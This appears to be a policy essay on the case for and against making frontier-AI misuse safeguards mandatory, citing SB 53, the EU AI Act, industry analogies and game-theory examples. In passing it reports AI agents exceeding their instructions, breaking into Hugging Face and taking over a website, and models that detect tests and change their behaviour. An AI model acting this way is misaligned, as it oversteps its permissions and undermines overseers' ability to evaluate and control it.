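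The law has not obviously made revisions easier to follow either. Of the 12 revisions Zhu examined, eight came with an explanation. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of the changes in the three from before 2026 and 67% in the five from 2026. Across all 12 revisions, the share of existing commitments that became weaker fell from 78% before 2026 to 72% in 2026. With so few revisions, either difference could be due to chance.

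xAI revised its framework in June 2026, making 44 substantive changes, and Zhu found no public explanation of them. One change replaced a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. The missing explanation may have broken SB 53's rule on publishing reasons for a change, but the rule covers only a "material modification", a term the law doesn't define.

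Most of what companies report under SB 53 is hard to verify. The public can check whether a framework exists and covers the required topics, but checking whether Heron's developer ran its tests honestly would require access to its records or models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned about this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

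In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still considered basic questions unresolved, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents. They concluded that California needed to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. They are well informed but not all independent, since one now works for the state office that receives the reports and another works for Anthropic.

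The law also did not cover the first hacks by AI models that exceeded their instructions, as Brandon Pho reported in September 2026 for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site (*California's first AI-safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). The law's narrow definition of an incident would also leave out many cases of misuse.

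No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be public. Large developers may have complied, or nobody may have been able to show that they hadn't. After less than a year, the absence of public cases is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Enforcement in Europe and New York

The European record is even shorter, because the Commission has only been able to fine developers since August 2026, and no fine appears to be public. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI following incidents that the companies disclosed themselves. An investigation could show whether the Commission can enforce the AI Act against a large developer, but it would show less about whether the Commission can discover something a company has hidden.

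Mistral, the only European company in the 2026 index, received the lowest overall grade. It has signed the EU code, which allows a company to give regulators its full framework without publishing it, so its poor grade may partly reflect what the public can't see. The index also can't show the effect of fines, because its evidence ends two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

A New York City law on hiring software provides an earlier test of mandatory disclosure. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18.

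Outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. The largest AI developers have less room to claim that SB 53 doesn't apply to them, because its threshold is a number. But each company still decides, under its own framework, whether a model's abilities are dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards.

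### What happened in the chemical industry

For older industries, there is data on results as well as documents. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental practices that its members had to adopt from 1989. In the early years, members faced no compulsory outside inspection and little risk of expulsion.

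*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' plants with those of non-members, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. It adjusted for each plant's size, its line of business and the toxicity of its emissions. Members tended to pollute more than similar companies, and after the programme began, their performance improved more slowly than that of non-members.

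The result does not support the idea that the promise alone made members cleaner. But the programme may not have caused the slower improvement, because companies chose whether to belong to the association, and heavy polluters may have had more to gain from a better public image.

The record on accidents was much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that the programme cut accidents at participating plants by more than two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mainly harms people outside the plant.

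Misuse of an AI model is more like pollution, because most of the harm falls on people outside the company. When a gang uses Heron to rob a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Theft of Heron's weights is more like an explosion, because the developer itself loses something valuable. On this reasoning, companies may protect their weights better than their low disclosure scores suggest, but may need more outside pressure to stop customers from harming other people.

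King and Lenox could count emissions because federal law required chemical plants inside and outside the programme to report them. AI researchers have no similar record of how often criminals misuse each model.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

The US nuclear industry combined voluntary checks with a strong regulator. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran the country's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute keeps the results from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

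Plants became more reliable. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The institute probably contributed, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Every operator joined the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the two bodies worked together at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave the owner more reason to listen to the institute, which then pressed the owner's board to deal with failures in top management. Senior executives left the following year.

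A similar arrangement could work for leading AI developers in some ways. There are few of them, a disaster at one could damage them all, and their engineers can recognize a weak test. The Frontier Model Forum already lets them share information, though it does not grade its members' safeguards. The signatories of the September 2026 accord have agreed to outside auditors, but no US regulator can order them to withdraw a model if an auditor finds a serious fault.

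The AI industry lacks other features of the nuclear industry. Most US electricity companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they rarely lost customers by helping another operator. AI developers compete for the same customers, and they have good reason not to let inspectors from rival companies see unreleased models. A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas a developer can change Heron every week, and criminals will look for new ways around each safeguard.

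### What companies would have done anyway

Neither the White House study nor the 2026 index shows how much companies changed because of a promise. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories and had no earlier scores to compare. OpenAI might have scored 83% without signing anything, since a company that sells to large businesses has other reasons to test its models. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories report what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether they changed their behaviour.

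The Seoul deadline probably affected when some companies published their frameworks, and the promise may have persuaded a few to publish at all. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by December 2025 there were twelve. xAI published its first draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

It is less clear that publishing their frameworks changed how companies released their models. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking the thresholds in xAI's framework to release decisions.

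Comparing companies' practices before and after a law can understate or overstate the law's effect. Companies knew that rules were coming and may have improved their practices early, which would make the effect look too small. Lawmakers also borrowed from existing company practices, and CSIS describes the shared approach as the product of "a complex coevolution between governments and companies". A developer can comply fully with a law based on its own practices without changing anything, so its compliance could be wrongly credited to the law.

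A stronger test would compare similar models just above and just below a legal threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations. If developers tested the models above it much more carefully, the law would be a likely reason. Too few models are near the threshold so far for a reliable comparison, and developers rarely publish how much computation they used.

Even that test would measure precautions rather than harm. Suppose Heron's developer bans 20 criminal groups in the year before a law takes effect and 40 in the year after. Misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at finding it. To tell which, researchers would need an independent count of attacks that used Heron, including those the developer missed.

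## What is the case for making the measures compulsory?

The compliance record is too short to show that legal duties prevent more misuse than promises do. The case for making the measures compulsory therefore rests mainly on four arguments about developers' incentives, their knowledge, and the scope of their promises.

### The victims are outsiders

A company usually pays for a precaution only if it expects to recover the cost. When criminals misuse a model, most of the loss falls on people who have no dealings with its developer. If both premises are true, developers will skip some precautions that would prevent far more loss than they cost, so the law should require them.

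Suppose a better filter for Heron would cost its developer $10 million a year and spare hospitals and other victims $40 million a year in losses. The developer would save only $2 million a year, by keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits. Installing the filter would therefore leave it $8 million a year worse off, even though the filter would prevent losses of four times its cost.

An economist might reply that this is a reason to make developers pay for the harm, not to tell them which filters to use. If victims could sue for everything they lost, Heron's developer would install the filter without being told to. The developer also knows better than an official whether another safeguard would work as well for less money.

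Lawsuits work badly against misuse. A hospital attacked by a criminal gang may never learn which AI model the gang used. If it does find out, the developer can blame the gang. People depicted in fake sexual images may find a lawsuit too expensive or too public. And a developer worth $5 billion can't pay for a catastrophe that causes $50 billion in damage, so the threat of being sued gives it little reason to worry about the other $45 billion in damage.

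Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and thinks complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him saying this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

### A developer that waits can lose ground

The second argument applies even if developers care about the harm. If waiting costs a developer money when its rivals don't wait, and no developer can count on its rivals to wait, each will release sooner than all of them would like. A rule that binds them all would then leave them better off.

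Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a finished model that is risky to release now. Each can release its model at once or hold it for 60 days to improve the safeguards. The illustrative payoffs below combine everything the companies care about, including sales, reputation and the risk of a disaster. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
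| **A releases** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds, A gets 8 by holding and 10 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 3 by holding and 5 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 5, although both would have got 8 by holding. A promise to hold doesn't help, because a developer that believes its rival will hold still gains by releasing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading developers.

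Now suppose the law penalises any developer that releases early. Releasing early gains a developer 2 more than holding, whatever its rival does (10 − 8 or 5 − 3), so holding becomes the better choice if the penalty is above 2 and is sure to be imposed. With a penalty of 3, releasing alone yields 7 instead of 10. Both developers then hold, each gets 8, and neither is penalised.

Anyone can see that a model is on sale, but a regulator could easily miss that its developer skipped the tests it was supposed to run first. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, a developer that weighs the average cost will expect to pay a quarter of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 units, rather than 2. If each unit in the table were worth $50 million, the penalty would have to be above $100 million if every offender were caught, and above $400 million if only one in four were.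 California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low in either case.

The result depends on how much a developer gains by releasing alone. Suppose that payoff is 7 instead of 10, perhaps because customers distrust a company that rushed while its rival waited. If B holds, A now gets 8 by holding and only 7 by releasing, so neither has a reason to break a mutual wait. Both releasing is also stable, because a developer that holds while its rival releases still gets 3 instead of 5. Each will therefore hold only if it is fairly confident that the other will. If A thinks B will hold with probability *q*, holding is better when

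8*q* + 3(1 − *q*) > 7*q* + 5(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above two-thirds. A credible pledge can provide that confidence without any penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every leading developer take in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done, to check whether it keeps its commitments. In this second case, such checks might be enough.

### Which case fits the evidence?

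Statements from people in the industry mostly fit the first case. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They were more worried about the speed of research than about misuse, but a developer that delays a release to improve its filters faces the same competition. The signatories may not be typical, since by one count they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

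Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also describes commercial pressure that could lead to a race to the bottom on safety. He thinks joint testing and shared information could reduce the danger, but that fear of competition law may deter companies from cooperating.

Companies' behavior is more mixed. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its latest delay, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

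In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains why caution might benefit a company. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, this effect lowers the reward for releasing alone, as in the change from 10 to 7. But he is describing his own company's success and gives no figures, and he accepts that the race to the bottom is also "very real".

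Anthropic's waiting period suggests that longer delays are harder for a company to adopt alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If waiting alone were easy, Anthropic could adopt the longer period now, although it may be starting with a short trial. Since February 2026, its promise to delay dangerous models has also depended on how close its competitors are.

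On this evidence, the second case fits short delays by a company with a clear lead, while the first fits delays of several months when a rival is close behind. A company is least likely to keep a pledge when it faces a long delay and a close rival, and a legal duty would add the most in that situation.

### Only the developer knows what its model can do

Heron's developer has the test results and the red team's report before the model goes on sale, and later gains records of how people use it. Hospitals, rival developers and officials can't guard against a danger they don't know about, but the developer may lose customers by telling them. The law should therefore require the developer to share the information they need.

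*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) noted that, until recently, governments had learned of new frontier models only when developers announced them or chose to give advance notice. Developers can still withhold bad news. In the spring of 2026, rogue OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials knew for weeks before the public did, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026). Nobody had misused the model, but a company could keep quiet about a criminal customer in the same way.

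The premise that only the developer understands Heron can also count against regulation, because officials may write bad rules and misread the reports they receive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a problem he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access may not show an overseer what a model can do, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. He presents his wider conclusions, which rest on his own ratings of six oversight arrangements, as hypotheses.

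Officials' lack of knowledge is a reason to start by requiring reports. Amodei says Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 for this reason, and expected the resulting evidence to help legislators write more precise rules later. Reports of misuse are also easier to interpret than reports about a model's inner workings, because police already understand stolen passwords and ransom payments. An agency that gets similar reports from three developers can also identify a gang when each developer has seen only part of its activity. Rost's concern applies more to tests before release, because a dangerous model that hides its abilities during testing could appear safe to release.

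### Pledges leave some companies out

A pledge binds only the companies that make it, and each of them can rewrite its own promises. Criminals can choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards. If five of six developers with similar models block a gang's requests, the gang can use the sixth developer's model. To prevent this, a rule has to cover all six developers, and none of them should be able to change it alone.

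Voluntary measures have left plenty of gaps. Meta didn't sign the EU's code, Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the September accord, and companies have weakened many of the promises they made.

Laws have gaps too, because a criminal in California can download an open model from a country with no such law. Legislators can also weaken laws, as New York did when it dropped its ban on releasing certain dangerous models before its law took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the EU had just agreed to cut back rules much like those OpenAI was requesting.

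A company can revise its voluntary framework in private and leave readers to find the differences, but a government usually has to weaken a law in public, where opponents can object before the change takes effect. A law can also cover foreign companies that sell in the country, as the EU's does, but it does much less about open weights that someone abroad has already published.

### Who is asking for binding rules

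On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. Six days later, OpenAI supported parts of a bill that would require independent audits. The company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

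OpenAI had previously resisted some state rules, and in 2025 it asked the White House for freedom from state laws (Nguyen, *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*). Axios (2025) reported that leading AI companies were then talking less about regulation and more about growth and beating China. By the summer of 2026, the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes how OpenAI's Lehane turned to the states and backed Illinois's compulsory audits. In September he acknowledged that OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in models' abilities.

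OpenAI could gain from the rules it wants. It says it already has stronger monitoring and requires models to be checked before wider internal use, so similar requirements might cost it less than they would some rivals. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and rules could reassure investors. But Lehane wants the requirements to cover only a handful of well-funded developers, which would spare small competitors.

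Twenty advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, and five individuals wrote to the Senate on 16 September. They asked for safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. They cited the summer's incidents involving AI agents, accounts from whistleblowers, and companies' failure to be fully open about models that escaped control.

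These groups don't sell leading models, but a new law would give them influence and could help them raise money. Some signatories have more specific interests. FAR.AI tests models, so compulsory evaluations could bring it work. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which a weaker federal law might override.

Amodei's case deals most directly with misuse. In June he wrote that legislation drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that models pose a serious cyber risk, and he expected biological risks to follow. He concluded that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous releases.

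Anthropic might gain more than most companies from slower competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called in September for a slowdown. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that only rich companies could afford the testing he wants, and that customers would have to move from open models to services like Anthropic's. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and Amodei would apply the tests only to models above a computing threshold.

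OpenAI and the coalition base their case mainly on AI agents that exceeded their instructions and on faster AI research. Those concerns may justify monitoring models during development, but they have little bearing on whether a developer should check its customers' identities. OpenAI's public policy agenda, however, links rules for the most advanced models to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

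### From incident reports to a veto

The four arguments support different measures, and none of them shows how strict a measure should be.

| Argument | Measures it supports most directly | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Victims are outsiders | Safeguards, testing, and the ability to roll back a model quickly | How much a safeguard may cost |
| Waiting alone is costly | The same tests or waiting period for all close rivals | How long they should wait |
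| Only the developer knows | Incident reports, shared test results, access for outside evaluators | Who decides whether to release |
| Pledges leave gaps | Duties for every developer above a threshold, with notice before changes to a framework | What standard the duties should set |

None of them makes a strong case for a compulsory board committee on its own. Directors answer mainly to shareholders, so they may undervalue losses to people outside the company just as managers do. A committee becomes more useful once other duties, such as those in SB 53, expose the company itself to losses.

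A government veto on releases is much harder to justify than a duty to report incidents. Belfield describes separate steps, in which a developer first tells the government about a planned model, later shares its test results, and may eventually need permission to release it. Hospitals' need for a warning justifies a report even if the officials who receive it can't judge whether Heron is safe to sell. Supporters of a veto have to show that officials, or the evaluators they rely on, can make that judgement well. They also have to show that a penalty after release would come too late, and that a veto would prevent more harm than it would cause by mistakenly blocking some safe models.

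In the two-developer example, a large enough penalty led to the 60-day wait without anyone having to approve a release. The case for a veto is stronger when the weights are open, because no penalty can recall them once they are released. If Heron is available only as a service, a regulator could instead require its developer to keep a safer version ready, and order a rollback to it when reports show serious misuse.

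## What is the case against making them compulsory?

Opponents of binding rules rarely deny that criminals misuse models, but they doubt that a law would prevent enough misuse to justify its burdens, or that it could reach the models criminals would choose. Some also think a law would make companies less honest about what they find.

### The tests are immature

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It singled out the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

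NIST's guidelines contain much of the evidence for this objection, in a list of seven difficulties:

- A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee every misuse.
- The model is only one part of the risk, because harm often also depends on equipment, materials and distribution.
- A model's size and training budget are imprecise guides to its dangerous abilities.
- Testers can't fully imitate criminals, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.
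- Test results may not hold in the real world. A model can look dangerous in a cheap test and harmless in a realistic one.
- Few people have the necessary expertise, and governments keep some information about weapons secret.
- Safeguards are often brittle, and there are few ways to check how they would perform under real conditions.

Errors of this kind matter more when a test decides whether a model can go on sale. Suppose a regulator's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, the test flags, on average, 4 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. About 70% of the models the regulator blocks are safe, and one dangerous model in five goes on sale with official approval.

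A law can also keep a weak test in force after criminals have learned to get round it. If a 2023 law had required models to refuse 95% of single harmful requests, Heron's developer might still be tuning its filters to pass that test, while gangs split their attacks into harmless-looking requests.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus and describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature. But it separates problems that experts can't yet solve from those where experts agree and companies fail to act. For example, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A law could require such a list without settling how to score the risks on it.

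Companies rely on the same poor tests when deciding whether to release a model, so leaving the decision to them doesn't make it better informed. But a mistake in a law affects every developer at once, while a company's mistake affects only its own models. That is a good reason to be wary of a fixed pass mark, but a much weaker reason to oppose a duty to report attacks or protect model weights, since neither requires forecasting what a model will do.

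### Small companies may pay the most

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies bend rules to their own advantage. Sacks made the same charge against the law Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*.

A rule can favour large companies even if it treats everyone alike, because many of its costs are fixed. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a company making high-risk AI, such as hiring software, would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system. That is 10 to 17% of a year's revenue for a company with €2 million, and less than 0.002% for one with €20 billion. The estimate doesn't cover the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Testing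 whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons would probably cost more.

The US state laws largely avoid this problem, because their main duties apply only to large developers. Even reaching their computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, the training would cost roughly $140 million, and a company with that much to spend can usually afford a safety team.

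The objection is stronger in Europe. At the same prices, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover smaller companies. Companies below every threshold may still be affected if the developers whose models they use raise prices or stop publishing weights.

Lobbying can also lead to exemptions from rules. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump postponed a broader version of his June order in May 2026, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the apparent exemption of open models from the government's review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Nvidia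 sells chips that people use to run open models, so it had a commercial interest in the exemption.

In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute proposes limiting new governance to clear market failures and to cases where legal uncertainty prevents important development. (FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.) Misuse can meet the first condition, because the victims are usually neither the developer nor the user. But someone still has to write the technical rules, and the largest developers employ many of the people who understand them.

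### A mandate could amount to a ban on open weights

A developer can't monitor or recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. A law that required every developer to be able to do so would therefore effectively ban open weights.

In *Policy Approaches* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned that restricting open weights could reduce transparency, slow research (including research on safety), and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. According to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, a 2024 report that the US government commissioned from the company Gladstone AI recommended outlawing the release of advanced models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

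Lawmakers can avoid an accidental ban through careful drafting. California's legislators, for instance, limited the shutdown duty in SB 1047 to copies under the developer's control. It is harder to decide whether to require tests before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to undergo the same tests as closed ones. He points to Meta, which sells access to its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that publishing the newer model's weights is no reason to test it less.

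Critics reply that such tests are pointless because users can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked.

He replies that people can remove the safeguards from closed models too, by retraining them or by training another model on their answers. This is only partly convincing, because a company that runs a model as a service can refuse to retrain it or cut off a suspicious customer. A better reply is that open models can be tested with their safeguards removed, and most would probably pass. The mandate would indeed ban any that failed, and its supporters would have to defend that ban.

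*Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. The Center for Data Innovation made a more modest request in its comments to NIST, for guidance that recognised the particular challenges of both open and closed models.

Foreign models remain a problem for compulsory measures. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and US law can apply to the companies that provide these services.

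Such a ban would hinder some attackers more than others. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so holding it in memory requires seven 80-gigabyte chips. A lone criminal might have to rent those chips from a cloud company, which could refuse to run the model, but a foreign intelligence service can buy its own.

### Britain fears losing access

On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, arguing that Britain might lose access to the models if it passed such a law. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also fear losing the AI Security Institute's early access to US tools. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that without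 advanced models, Britain would lack technology it needs to defend itself against the risks they create.

In its 2024 manifesto, written in opposition, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the government had yet to act. They also explained that acting alone is difficult for Britain because it has neither Washington's direct influence over AI companies nor the EU's market power.

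The best evidence on lost access comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Regulation was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, so Reynolds's concern has some basis.

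But the main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, although its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, though European programmers could build on it from the start.

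Britain has also lost access without passing a testing law. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models, and suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House separately blocked British officials from testing advanced US models, then reversed the decision in October. Even if avoiding regulation pleases the companies, Washington can still withdraw access.

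Reynolds faces opposition at home as well. Business Quarter reports that the day before his interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, including for models with open weights. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed the lack of legal powers to examine models among ten gaps in British policy. The committee of MPs warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when officials and a company disagree about safety. Its chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

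The government has not ruled out compulsory measures. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules to follow after it consults industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The powers could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

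Smith criticises the breadth of these powers and the short time for debate. She also cites GovAI's 7% figure as evidence that regulation already delays British access, but doesn't mention that data protection law caused most of the delays. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would leave the British market to avoid a test. Reynolds would prefer an international agreement, which Britain plans to pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

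### The American argument about China

In the United States, the concern is that regulation will help a rival overtake American companies. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It also advised caution about regulation, according to Ritchie and colleagues. If US rules slowed only American developers, China might be first to build a model that could break into power grids, and US law would have no influence over how it was used.

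The strength of the case depends largely on what a rule requires. Reporting an attack or checking a customer's identity takes little time from the people who train models. If developers had to wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, they could lose half of a six-month lead. A delay before public sale would set them back less, because research could continue inside the company.

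China also regulates its own developers, though its pre-launch assessments focus mainly on political and other unlawful content. MacCarthy thinks the United States could gain leverage by requiring all models, including Chinese ones, to pass its safety tests before entering the American market. He argues that exempting open models gives up that leverage.

### Misuse is already a crime

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research team, opposed SB 1047, arguing that safety depends on how people use a technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, the law should punish the person who builds the bomb, not the maker of the motor.

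Trump's June 2026 order takes a similar approach by making testing voluntary. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order is stricter with offenders. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, explain that its instruction to prioritise prosecutions also covers people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data for a crime. The order also gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal cyber defences, according to the lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026).

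Prosecution works only if police can find and arrest the offender. It offers little protection against a foreign government's hackers, a ransom gang in a country that won't extradite its members, or an attacker who expects to die. Many laws also put duties on businesses whose customers might commit crimes. Banks, for example, have to check for money laundering even though it is already illegal.

Other defences may prevent more harm, which is a more difficult point for supporters of a mandate. NIST acknowledges that the real risk may depend more on existing controls, such as those on dangerous materials, than on the model. Stan (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* that Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said that testing is not enough and that countries must harden their defences.

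Suppose an attacker using Heron has a 50% chance of designing a weapon, a 10% chance of then getting the materials and a 20% chance of then producing it. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. Halving any one of these figures cuts the total to 0.5%, so the government should start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. If that is the chance of getting the materials, better controls on them would also work against attackers who used a different model or none.

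That argument is about where to spend money first. Halving two of the figures would reduce the chance to 0.25%, so a safeguard on Heron may still be worth its cost after the government has tightened controls on materials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also favours combining approaches, and lists five that may be necessary, including criminalising misuse and placing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

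### Companies may stop looking for problems

A developer that has to disclose bad test results can avoid having any by not running the test. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that compulsory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know, but that companies may learn more about their products if they can keep bad findings to themselves.

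For example, suppose a test of Heron costs $2 million and has a 70% chance of a good result, which would reassure customers and bring in $10 million. If the developer can stay silent about a bad result, and customers can't tell whether it ran the test, the developer expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 2 = $5 million. Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose the results of any test they run, and a bad result would cost $20 million in lost sales. The expected gain becomes 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 2 = −$1 million, so the developer doesn't test.

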